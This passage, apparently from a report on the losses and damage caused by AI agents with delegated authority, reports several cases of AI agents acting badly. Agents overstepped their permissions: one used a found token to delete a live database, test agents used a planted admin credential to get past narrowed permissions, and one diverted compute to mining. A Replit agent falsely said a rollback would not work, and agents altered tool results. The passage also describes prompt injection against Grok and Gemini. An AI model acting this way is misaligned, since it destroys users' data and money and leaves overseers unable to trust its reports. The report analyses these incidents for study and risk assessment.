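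The attackers got that information in June. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) describes how an engineer on the wallet team, trying to install an AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and ended up with a doctored copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and the rest of the team did.

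In September the attackers reached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone on a recruitment site posed as a project director at a company that didn't exist, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). After the interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test onto a work computer. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that malicious code in the test ran during setup and that Binance's security software missed it.

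On October 20 the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to get into two wallet engineers' machines. On one machine they found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which are packaged environments for running software. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy a container with a malicious script. The script reached the service that signs Binance's transactions, and a blockchain accepts any transfer with a valid signature, no matter who requested it.

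The FBI blames the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a hacking group sponsored by the North Korean state. North Korea denies any role. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts during the year. If those 57 and the successful theft were the only attempts, Binance stopped more than 98 percent of them and still lost $6.3 billion.

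### What the AI tool contributed

Greig reports that Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. Public accounts of Binance's report don't explain what the tool was for, what it had permission to do, or whether the attackers fooled it or just used it as the engineer could have. If it could run commands on other people's computers, Binance had given it considerable authority over operations, but if it only answered questions about internal systems, it may have done little more than save the attackers some searching. Binance rebuilt the tool afterwards, which would be a sensible precaution in either case.

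Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new part of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal calls the attack the first large public case to raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI. The other steps were a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, stolen credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, none of which required an AI model, in Segal's view.

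Segal is probably right about this, since Greig notes that the methods resemble those in dozens of earlier North Korean attacks. But the attackers may not have needed the new step. They had already controlled an engineer's computer for weeks and might have reached the other two machines by stealing passwords or sending a colleague an infected file. They got the money through access to the signing service, and there is no public evidence that the AI tool had such access.

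Segal mainly advises engineers to run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards. This advice also has little to do with AI. Following it could have stopped the September infection without any change to the AI tool's permissions.

On current evidence, the theft could probably have happened without the tool's authority, although it might have taken longer. Binance's findings are preliminary, and this assessment could change if an outside review shows that the tool gave the attackers access they couldn't have gained otherwise.

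### Why the thefts continued after the halt

The first transfers moved 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five internet-connected wallets in four minutes, starting at 20:05 UTC on October 29. An internal alert about large transfers prompted an investigation, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin then left the exchange. Binance suspended withdrawals, yet the last theft came at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first.

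Suspending withdrawals blocked only the usual way of moving assets out of Binance. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) explains that the attackers, after reaching the signing service, had used EIP-7702 to create permissions to move assets without going through Binance's withdrawal system. EIP-7702 is a feature of the Ethereum blockchain that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a smart contract.

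Binance had no procedure ready for revoking these permissions, so staff had to devise one during the attack. Binance spreads the signing of transactions across several parts of its system, so no single key could revoke them all at once. This design normally makes theft harder, because a thief can't empty a wallet by stealing one key, but here it slowed the defenders. Staff finished revoking the permission on one wallet at 00:10, after the last theft.

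Agents can leave a similar problem behind. If the owner of the invoice business switched off a hijacked agent, any standing orders it had set up at the bank would continue each month until the owner found and cancelled them.

### How much of the money came back

Binance and other platforms froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the estimated $6.34 billion stolen. Freezing the money stops the thieves from moving it but doesn't return it to Binance. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported on November 22 that Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered.

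The thieves moved the rest quickly. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that the thieves made about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, according to Greig. By late November, Elliptic had traced $149 million in bitcoin to coinjoins, which combine many people's payments to hide where the money came from. Another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack.

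Binance also announced much higher percentages, but these measure how much of the missing cryptocurrency it had replaced at its own expense. Binance (2026) put the figure at 90 percent in a statement on October 31. In *Binance says it’s in ‘very strong’ health after record $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), published on November 3, its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, gave 95 percent. The incident report, published the same day, put the figure for October 31 at 98 percent.

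The figures don't fit a single measure that rises over time, possibly because the 90 percent is a share of the stolen value while the 98 percent is a share of Binance's total holdings of the affected cryptocurrencies. The second figure could be higher because those holdings include coins that weren't stolen.

Binance had repaid its customers by early December, according to *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026). It used its own treasury, part of an insurance fund for futures trading, and part of SAFU, its emergency fund for users, which is now down to about $500 million. The repayments moved the loss from customers to Binance but did not reduce it. Even if Binance recovers everything frozen by early November, it will have lost about $3.5 billion, unless investigators recover more.

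### Grok and Bankrbot

The transfer involving Grok and Bankrbot was very small by comparison, but it depended entirely on delegated authority. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to people on the social network X. Bankrbot is a separate program that makes cryptocurrency transactions when users ask for them in posts. Grok's account had a wallet that Bankrbot could operate, so a post by Grok could trigger a payment.

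Someone manipulated Grok into posting an instruction to transfer tokens, and Bankrbot sent tokens worth about $150,000. Both programs were working roughly as designed. Grok answers strangers, and Bankrbot acts on posts from accounts with wallets. Connecting them gave anyone who could influence Grok's wording a chance to spend the money in Grok's wallet.

The post would have been harmless without the connection to the wallet. An allowlist of recipients enforced by Bankrbot would also have prevented the transfer to a stranger. The $150,000 is the value of the tokens that left the wallet, so the final loss would be smaller if the recipient returned any of them.

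### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026, an OpenAI employee built a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Within three days of going live, the bot tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on X but sent everything it held. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes the transfer as an error.

The loss was possible because the bot could transfer its whole balance without approval. If large payments had needed its operator's approval, the operator could have noticed that the tip was the entire balance. A $500 spending cap enforced outside the model would have limited the loss from that payment to $500. The instruction to make no mistakes did not limit spending as a cap would have. As with other cryptocurrency transfers, getting the money back depended on the recipient.

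The bot put the loss at about $250,000, while its operator estimated about $450,000. Both may be reasonable values for the same holdings. The estimates could use prices from different times, since the price of a small cryptocurrency can change a lot within hours. Or one estimate could account for the fact that selling a large amount at once usually pushes the price down, so the seller gets less than the quoted price.

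The operator started with $50,000, so the rest of the loss was a gain of $200,000 to $400,000 that the bot had held for at most a few days. The operator still lost something of value, but a headline figure of $450,000 overstates the cash that anyone had put at risk.

### Smaller losses

Anthropic documented a much smaller loss in 2025, when it let a Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office. The model chose the stock and set the prices. Employees talked it into giving discounts and free items, and it sold some goods for less than it had paid. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800 in roughly a month.

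The employees were partly testing the model, so ordinary customters might have cost the shop less. But a spending cap would not have stopped the model from discounting its stock or giving it away, because a discount isn't a payment. The shop would have needed a separate rule, such as a minimum price for each item.

An AI system can also cost a company money without having access to its funds. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information about bereavement fares that a chatbot on its website had given a passenger, and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. The chatbot couldn't issue refunds and only had authority to answer customers on the airline's behalf.

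### Losses wrongly blamed on agents

Some secondary websites blame AI agents for the theft of tens of millions of dollars in January 2026 from Step Finance, a platform for managing investments on the Solana blockchain. The company said that attackers had compromised its executives' devices, which could give a thief access to its wallets without using an agent. The theft belongs with ordinary hacking unless there is evidence that an agent could make the transfers and that the thieves used it to do so.

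Landymore's headline about Binance contains a similar mistake. It attributes the theft to employees' "vibe coding" (creating software by describing it to an AI model). The engineer in June was only trying to install an AI coding tool, and the malware was the fake copy of Homebrew. A search for any other popular program could have led to the same infection.

Attackers stole more than $100 million in bitcoin from users of Coldcard, a device for storing cryptocurrency. Its maker, the Canadian company Coinkite, had used AI tools to review the device's software, but the tools missed the flaw that the attackers exploited. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) therefore classifies the theft as an AI incident. Relying on the review may have been a mistake, particularly if a human expert would have found the flaw. But this is a less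 obvious case of losses from AI agents, because the tools had no authority over anyone's bitcoin and restricting what they could spend would not have prevented the theft.

### The cases by cause

| Case | Amount | Authority of the AI system | Would the loss have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation of the victim's agent** | | | |
| Grok and Bankrbot | About $150,000 | Could trigger payments by posting | No |
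| Anthropic's shop (partly error) | More than $200 | Set prices and chose stock | No |
| **Error by the AI system** | | | |
| Lobstar Wilde | $250,000 to $450,000 | Could send its whole balance | No |
| Air Canada | About C$800 | Answered customers | No |
| **Hacking** | | | |
| Binance | About $6.34 billion | Unclear | Probably |
| Coldcard | More than $100 million | None over the money | Yes |
| Step Finance | Tens of millions of dollars | None shown | Yes, by the company's account |

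### Why the record is incomplete

No general rule requires businesses or consumers to report that an agent has lost their money, so the known cases are mostly ones that outsiders could see. Grok and Lobstar Wilde both operated on X, and anyone can look up transfers on a public blockchain. If the invoice agent sent £940 to a criminal by bank transfer, only the business and the banks would have records of it. This may partly explain why such a large share of the known cases involve cryptocurrency.

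Employees may also have reasons not to report a hack. Segal notes that someone whose computer was infected through a fake job interview has to admit to job hunting to report it. Someone who gave an agent more access than company policy allowed would similarly have to admit to that.

Losses from trading agents may be especially hard to recognize. Finder lists five platforms that introduced these agents for ordinary customers in 2026: Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull. If an agent misunderstands an instruction and buys a stock that then falls, the loss looks like any other bad investment in the account. Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did, but only if someone suspects an error and asks.

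There is also no common definition of an AI-related loss. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a monitor that collects both AI incidents and hazards (events that could lead to harm). Its entry *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) covers a product that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade from customers' accounts without built-in loss limits, and *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) covers another launch. Neither entry describes an actual loss.

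The OECD entry *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) reports more than $600 million stolen by attackers who used AI. Another OECD entry, *Bybit's AI System Blocks $300 Million in Crypto Fraud* (2026), describes an AI system that prevented losses, but also mentions $17 billion lost to AI-enabled cryptocurrency scams in 2025. Together with the Coldcard theft, these two sums total $17.7 billion, but none of the entries attributes any of this money to an agent that had authority to spend it.

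Even someone who suspects an agent may struggle to prove what it did. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that the agent's provider may hold the logs, so a customer has to get the evidence from the company it is complaining about. An agent's own account isn't reliable enough to replace the logs. The paper cites an investigation of a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed. There is no sign that Lobstar Wilde falsified anything, but its $250,000 estimate still needs to be checked against the blockchain's records.

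Complete logs don't solve the problem either. Hua and colleagues built software to detect broken rules in agents' records and tested it on three benchmarks. It found violations in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained them. Many agents record a user's permission only as part of a conversation, so software can't easily check whether the user approved a particular action. When the researchers made agents record approvals and actions in a structured form, the detection rate rose to 79.8 percent.

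Nobody has counted the agents that can spend money, so nobody can calculate the rate at which they lose it. Losses of $500,000 would average $50 per agent if 10,000 agents had that authority, but 5 cents if 10 million did.

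## What damage or injury can follow from authority over operations?

AI agents with authority over operations have deleted live databases, their backups and, reportedly, a finished season of a television show. Others have run up computing bills. There appears to be no well-documented case of a language-model agent physically injuring someone through its own action, but few agents have controlled anything that could do so.

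### Why a deletion has no price

A spending cap can't limit a deletion, because the request doesn't include an amount to check against the cap. The loss from deleting a database table, changing who can open a folder or shipping an order from a warehouse depends on facts that aren't in the request.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approvals for their coding agents because the confirmations interrupted their work. Two of the agents then deleted tables from production databases, the live ones a business runs on. Both were temporary tables that a developer had just created and planned to rebuild, so the company lost nothing. But its controls didn't distinguish a temporary table from a critical one, so an agent could have deleted a critical table during another task.

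The same command from an agent can do more or less damage depending on the backups. Suppose an agent deletes the records of the small business that receives about eight invoices a day. If last night's backup works, a clerk has to re-enter eight invoices at most. If the latest backup is three weeks old, the clerk has to re-enter about 120, which takes 30 hours at 15 minutes each. With no backup, rebuilding a year's 2,000 records takes 500 hours.

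Limiting the number of deletions doesn't help much, because one command can delete a whole database. A rule can require permission for each destructive action, but Hua and colleagues note that this covers only what the agent's tools record. If the agent uses a shell, a general-purpose program that runs typed commands, the owner can approve the exact command without knowing what it will delete. In one of their case studies, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol put the wrong location in a deletion command and wiped the user's home folder.

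### How an action becomes a cost

When a business loses data, the disruption may cost more than re-entering the data. While its invoice records are missing, the business can't tell which suppliers it has paid. It may have to stop paying all of them, and some may stop delivering. An online shop loses sales while its database is down.

A changed permission can go months without causing a loss. If an agent made a folder of suppliers' bank details public, the business would carry on as normal until a criminal found the folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, found that secrets such as passwords and keys leaked in 17 percent of them.

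A service can also keep running on wrong data, which may be more dangerous than an outage because nobody knows to stop it. If an agent at a catering company overwrote the allergy field in customers' records, the kitchen would keep sending out meals that could trigger allergic reactions. This is probably the easiest way for an office agent's mistake to injure someone.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a platform for creating software, deleted the production database of an application that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building with it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change anything. The agent was working in the development environment but had access to the live data, so Lemkin's instruction was the only safeguard against the deletion.

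The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. According to The Stack, Replit's own quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. A user who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding the data, so a false report can add to the damage from the original mistake.

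Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollbacks and added a mode for planning changes without touching live systems. The separation is probably the most useful change, because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying a freeze.

### Later deletions

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes two similar cases. At DataTalks.Club, a community for people who work with data, an agent ran a command to remove a set of cloud resources, but the file listing those resources was out of date. At the software company PocketOS, a credential problem blocked an agent's work on a test system. The agent took a token with much wider access from an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the live database. The deletion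 took nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*).

| Case | What the agent had access to | What it deleted | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database, from a development tool | The database | Full, by rollback |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Cloud infrastructure | The database and its automatic snapshots | A day later, from a copy held by Amazon |
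| PocketOS, April 2026 | Hosting account, through a token it found | The database and the backups stored with it | From the hosting provider's own backups |
| Claude Opus 5 user, July 2026 | Live database, which it mistook for a test copy | The database | Partial, from backups |
| Swedish reality show, October 2026 | Production server | The final cut of a season | None reported |

Kaya and colleagues observe that in the first three cases the data survived in a place the agent couldn't reach. The customers were also lucky, since DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both relied on copies that another company happened to have. Backups can also exist but be incomplete, as in the Claude Opus 5 case that Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

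The television case may take the most work to repair, because editors would have to make months of decisions again from the raw footage. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* both treat the agent's role as reported rather than proved.

Among the 207 file incidents and exploits, victims could not fully recover their data in 40 percent of those with a known outcome. People who get their files back have less reason to complain in public, so the share among all incidents may be lower.

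Supervising an agent as it works offers limited protection. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an incident in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted more than 460 files a second. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 episodes from public complaints about coding agents. No one reported noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the person noticed only after the damage. This is partly because the study used complaints, and someone who stops an agent in time may never file one.

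An agent can also lose an instruction during a task. An agent built on OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a director of AI alignment at Meta, who had told it to wait for approval. Hua and colleagues report the director's explanation that the agent lost the instruction when it summarized its conversation history to save space.

### What affects the damage in tests

Kaya and colleagues also ran 9,468 trials in which agents carried out ordinary database tasks that contained hidden hazards. In one task, the agent had to clean up a test system beside the live one. The agents used small, freely downloadable models that are much weaker than the leading ones.

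With default settings, the choice of database software mattered about as much as the choice of model. Agents permanently destroyed protected records in 15 percent of trials on MySQL and SQLite, two common database programs, but in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra. Agents also made destructive mistakes on Cassandra, but by default Cassandra saves a copy before it deletes or empties a table. Across models, the rate of permanent destruction ranged from 3.0 to 16.8 percent.

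These figures overstate how serious the losses were. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy. When only original records are counted, the highest loss rate for any database program was 11 percent. The researchers had also cleared the log that MySQL could have used to rebuild its data.

Narrower permissions prevented some damage, such as the deletion of a whole table. But they barely reduced the loss of original records on four of the eight database programs tested this way, partly because the agents could still delete records one by one. Ordinary work often requires permission to delete individual records, and that permission usually lets an agent delete many of them.

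Some agents got around the narrower permissions by using an administrator's credential that the researchers had planted in a table. Two of the models found it in 104 trials and used it in 24 of those trials, mostly to make a change that their own permissions didn't allow. The PocketOS agent did much the same with the token it found, so an agent's real authority includes that of any credential it can read.

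### Unexpected bills

Agents can also spend money without using a payment tool. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found 48 incidents in which coding agents caused a financial loss, mostly by ordering more cloud computing than the task needed. In another of Hua and colleagues' case studies, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, which was not part of its task.

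Computing is usually billed by the hour, so the cost depends on when somebody switches the machines off. If an agent starts 20 machines at $4 an hour each, the first hour costs $80. If nobody notices for a 60-hour weekend, the bill is $4,800. A cap on the company card won't stop this if the cloud provider charges the card only at the end of the month.

Outsiders can bear the cost too: in 2026 OpenAI agents reached other organizations' systems without permission.

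### Has an agent physically injured anyone?

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of incidents, flaws and demonstrations. In 336 of them, a language model or another generative system acted, and 81 of these involved real harm, such as lost data. In another 44 records, the system that acted wasn't generative, and 43 of these involved real harm. The registry covers only generative systems and physically embodied ones, so the 44 are presumably driverless vehicles and other machines. The counts include only what people have published, so they don't measure how often each kind of system fails.

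In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Both cars ran on specialized driving software, so they were not AI agents in the sense of a language model with tools, but they show that people can be hurt or killed when software controls heavy equipment.

The best-known evidence for buildings is a 2025 demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation and got Google's Gemini to switch off the lights, open the shutters and turn on the boiler in an apartment. Nobody was hurt, but an attacker who did this in winter, or in a building with frail residents, might cause real harm. No injury from an agent running industrial equipment has been established either.

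In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said that courts had not yet had to decide who is responsible when an AI makes a prescribing mistake. She had seen little evidence of such claims, but very few AI systems can prescribe anything, so the lack of claims is weak evidence that AI prescribing is safe.

Harm from a chatbot's words is better documented than harm from an agent's actions. In 2025, US doctors described a man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting out chloride, replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, and developed bromide poisoning. ChatGPT didn't order the chemical or change anything outside the conversation. Kumar and colleagues put cases in which a person acted on an AI's output in a separate category. Of the 36 records in that category, 31 involved real harm. Limits on an agent's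 authority wouldn't prevent these injuries, because the person takes the action.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing how to give an AI medical authority in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot that lets its AI issue a patient's first acne prescription without a doctor's visit. The patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face, and the AI produces a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. The program covers mild to moderate acne, and clinicians handle any medication that isn't applied to the skin, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

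ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For roughly the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a clinician.

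In the terms used for the invoice business, the AI first prepares an action for approval, then acts within limits. Only the first stage can prevent an error from reaching a patient. In the second, a patient could use the wrong cream for a week before anyone noticed, and in the third, for a month or more.

Suppose the AI makes a harmful error once in every 1,000 prescriptions, each patient gets one prescription, and physicians recognize every error they see. The chance that *n* reviewed prescriptions include at least one error is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. ABC News doesn't give an expected number of patients for the third stage, so the table uses an assumed rate of 1,000 prescriptions a month.

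| Stage | Prescriptions issued | Prescriptions reviewed | Chance of catching an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients 1 to 100 | 100 | 100 | 9.5% |
| Patients 101 to 600 | 500 | 500 | 39% |
| One month of sampling | 1,000 | 100 | 9.5% |
| Nine months of sampling | 9,000 | 900 | 59% |

Over the first 600 patients, the chance of catching this error is 45 percent, so the AI would more often than not reach the third stage without anyone seeing it. Nine months of sampling would probably catch one harmful prescription, but by then about nine patients would have received one, and the sample would miss about eight of them. Checking a tenth of prescriptions every week instead of every month would find errors sooner but wouldn't change these odds.

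Physicians would have to review about 3,000 prescriptions to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error. If they reviewed 10 percent of prescriptions, the AI would have issued 30,000 by then, about 30 of them harmful.

Nolla must also meet safety targets and get the state's written approval before each new stage. One target is 95 percent agreement with physicians, which allows five disagreements in the first 100 cases. This target can catch an AI that is often wrong, but not one that is wrong once in 1,000 cases. Another target is zero serious adverse events, but an AI with that error rate would have a 55 percent chance of making no errors at all with the first 600 patients.

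Other parts of the program are better at finding rare errors. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If the error rate were one in 1,000, about ten of those cases would contain errors, and a careful check should find them if the test cases resembled real patients. Weekly check-ins should also reveal when a cream irritates the skin or doesn't work. Finding an error without early symptoms, such as a treatment that is unsafe in pregnancy, would be more likely to depend on the monthly sample.

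In an earlier Utah pilot, physicians review more cases, but the drugs are riskier. The health technology company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and high blood pressure. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Reviewing those 1,250 cases gives a 71 percent chance of catching an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

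After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every renewal at that point, so the lack of reported incidents mostly reflects the AI and the practitioner working together.

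## How does expected loss grow as more authority is delegated?

An agent faces more attacks as it handles more payments, and it loses more to each successful attack as its limit rises. In the simplest model, doubling both the number of payments and the limit quadruples the expected loss. Actual losses could grow faster if larger sums attract more criminals, or more slowly if models improve, and nobody has enough data yet to say which.

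### The calculation

Expected loss is the probability of each possible loss multiplied by its size, added together. For attacks on payment agents, it depends on five quantities, which the table lists with values for the small business with 2,000 invoices a year, whose agent pays anything up to £1,000 without approval. The values are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates from data.

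| Quantity | Symbol | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | *N* | 1 |
| Malicious items each agent meets in a year | *m* | 4 (1 in 500 invoices) |
| Chance that one malicious item succeeds | *p* | 2% |
| Money that one successful attack can reach | *V* | £1,000 |
| Share of the money recovered | *r* | 0 |

The expected loss is *N* × *m* × *p* × *V* × (1 − *r*), or 1 × 4 × 0.02 × £1,000 × 1, which comes to £80 a year.

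Splitting the invoices between two agents would double *N*, but each agent would read half as many invoices, so the expected loss would stay the same. *V* can be larger than the cap on a single payment. For example, if one false change of bank details redirected ten payments before anyone noticed, *V* could be £10,000 and the expected loss £800. *r* should include only money recovered from the thief, not a refund from the bank.

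Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults by the amount owed and the share of it they would lose. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt this to agents. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how far the harm can reach. They also note that a leaked customer record and a mistaken payment have no common unit. Adding the two together requires first deciding what a record is worth, so the calculation works better for payments than for operations.

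### Repeated exposure

The average loss is £80 a year, but in most years the agent loses nothing. If attacks are independent, all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula given earlier. For four malicious invoices, that is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 percent. Over ten years the agent would receive 40, and the chance of at least one loss would be 55 percent.

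Attacks are independent if the result of one doesn't change the chance that the next succeeds. This is unlikely if one criminal sends four copies of the same invoice to the same agent. In the extreme case, the agent either accepts all four or rejects all four. The chance of any loss then falls from 7.8 to 2 percent, but the loss is £4,000 instead of £1,000, so the expected loss is still £80.

The next table returns to independent attacks and varies the agent's authority.

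| Invoices a year | Money one attack can reach | Chance of a loss in a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | £1,000 | 7.8% | £80 |
| 4,000 | £1,000 | 14.9% | £160 |
| 2,000 | £2,000 | 7.8% | £160 |
| 4,000 | £2,000 | 14.9% | £320 |
| 2,000 | £50,000 | 7.8% | £4,000 |

Doubling both the invoices and the limit quadruples the expected loss, from £80 to £320. Raising the reachable amount to £50,000 instead multiplies the original £80 by 50, to £4,000, and this business would gain nothing because none of its invoices is for more than £1,000.

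The same figures help show when a person should check payments. The expected loss per invoice is 4p with £1,000 reachable and £2 with £50,000 reachable. If the owner's time is worth £20 an hour, a one-minute check costs about 33p. A check that caught half of the false payments would save 2p per invoice in the first case and £1 in the second, so it would be worth doing only in the second. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that intervening is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent is at least as large as its cost. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes pricing each action with lasting effects before it runs and charging that price to a limited reserve. Both ideas need a reasonable estimate of the risk.

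Expected loss is also an incomplete guide for anyone who can't absorb a bad year. If the invoice business has £60,000 in the bank, a 7.8 percent chance of losing £50,000 matters more to its owner than the £4,000 average. Banks cover expected losses through the interest they charge and hold capital for much worse years. Nagaraj and Lee explain that the usual formula bases that capital on a loss that should be exceeded in only one year in 1,000. With the £1,000 limit and independent attacks, that loss would be £2,000, or 25 times the expected loss.

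### Why losses may not grow in proportion

The table varies only the agent's authority. In practice, more authority may also change the number of attacks and their chance of success.

Richer targets are likely to attract more attacks, because an attempt is worth making only if the likely proceeds exceed its cost. Suppose that raising the reachable amount from £1,000 to £50,000 also tripled the number of malicious invoices, from four to 12 a year. The expected loss would be £12,000, which is 150 times the original £80. It would have risen only 50-fold if the number of invoices had stayed at four. If the number of attacks grows in proportion to *V* raised to some power *a*, the expected loss grows in proportion to *V* raised to the power 1 + *a*. With *a* at 0.5, doubling *V* would multiply the expected loss by about 2.8.

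The evidence for this effect is weak. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports a survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders by Darwinium, which sells fraud prevention. It found that 57 percent of banks had encountered deepfakes "multiple times" in the previous year, compared with 33 percent of e-commerce firms. This fits the idea that criminals prefer richer targets, but Darwinium's Michael Rodriguez says banks' processes are probably also easier to attack this way. A shop mostly has to verify a card, while a bank has to verify a person or business. These figures are also for deepfakes, which are not attacks on agents.

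Attackers may not know how much an agent can spend. A criminal who emails the same forged invoice to thousands of firms can't see their payment limits, so raising one firm's limit might not attract more of these invoices. The limit would matter more to an attacker who had already read the firm's accounts or email and could choose the amount accordingly.

People may also check less as they come to trust an agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, lists overreliance by human operators among the common risks. Suppose the owner of the invoice business reviews every payment and at first catches 80 percent of the false ones. The effective chance of success is then 0.4 percent and the expected loss is £16. If the owner becomes careless and catches only 20 percent, the expected loss rises to £64, although the agent's authority hasn't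 changed. There seems to be no good measurement of how quickly people who supervise payment agents become careless.

The two effects can combine, because an owner who has come to trust an agent may both check it less and raise its limit. Multiplying the average success rate of attacks by the average amount they can reach then understates the expected loss. Suppose that in half of all businesses attacks succeed 1 percent of the time and can reach £1,000, while in the other half they succeed 3 percent of the time and can reach £9,000. The average success rate is 2 percent and the average amount is £5,000, so multiplying them gives £100 per attack. The true expected loss is £140, because the largest sums are in the businesses that are easiest to attack. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, and Nagaraj and Lee expect it in agents too.

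Better models and better checks reduce expected loss. Trout and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025 an index of incidents involving advanced AI grew about 3.8-fold while an index of its use grew about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. If the success rate of attacks on the invoice agent fell by the same proportion, *p* would drop from 2 to 0.4 percent and the expected loss from £80 to £16.

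That comparison supports only a rough conclusion, because it covers three years and mostly consumer products, and its incidents range from lawsuits to misuse that companies had already blocked. It also leaves out the size of the losses, and Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more costly. Total incidents still nearly quadrupled, because use grew faster than reliability improved. The same could happen inside one business. If the owner responded to the fivefold improvement by giving the agent access to £50,000, the expected loss would be £800, ten times the figure for the worse model with the lower limit.

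### Many agents failing together

Suppose a million agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss in a given year. If they fail independently, about 1,000 of them will cause a loss each year, and the total will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. If they all share one flaw that makes them fail together once in 1,000 years on average, most years will have no losses and the rare bad year will have a million. The average is 1,000 losses a year in both cases.

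At £1,000 per loss, independent failures would cost about £1 million a year, which companies could plan for. The shared flaw would cause no losses for years, then £1 billion of losses at once. Past experience would give little warning, because even with the flaw present throughout, there would be a 99 percent chance of going ten years without a loss.

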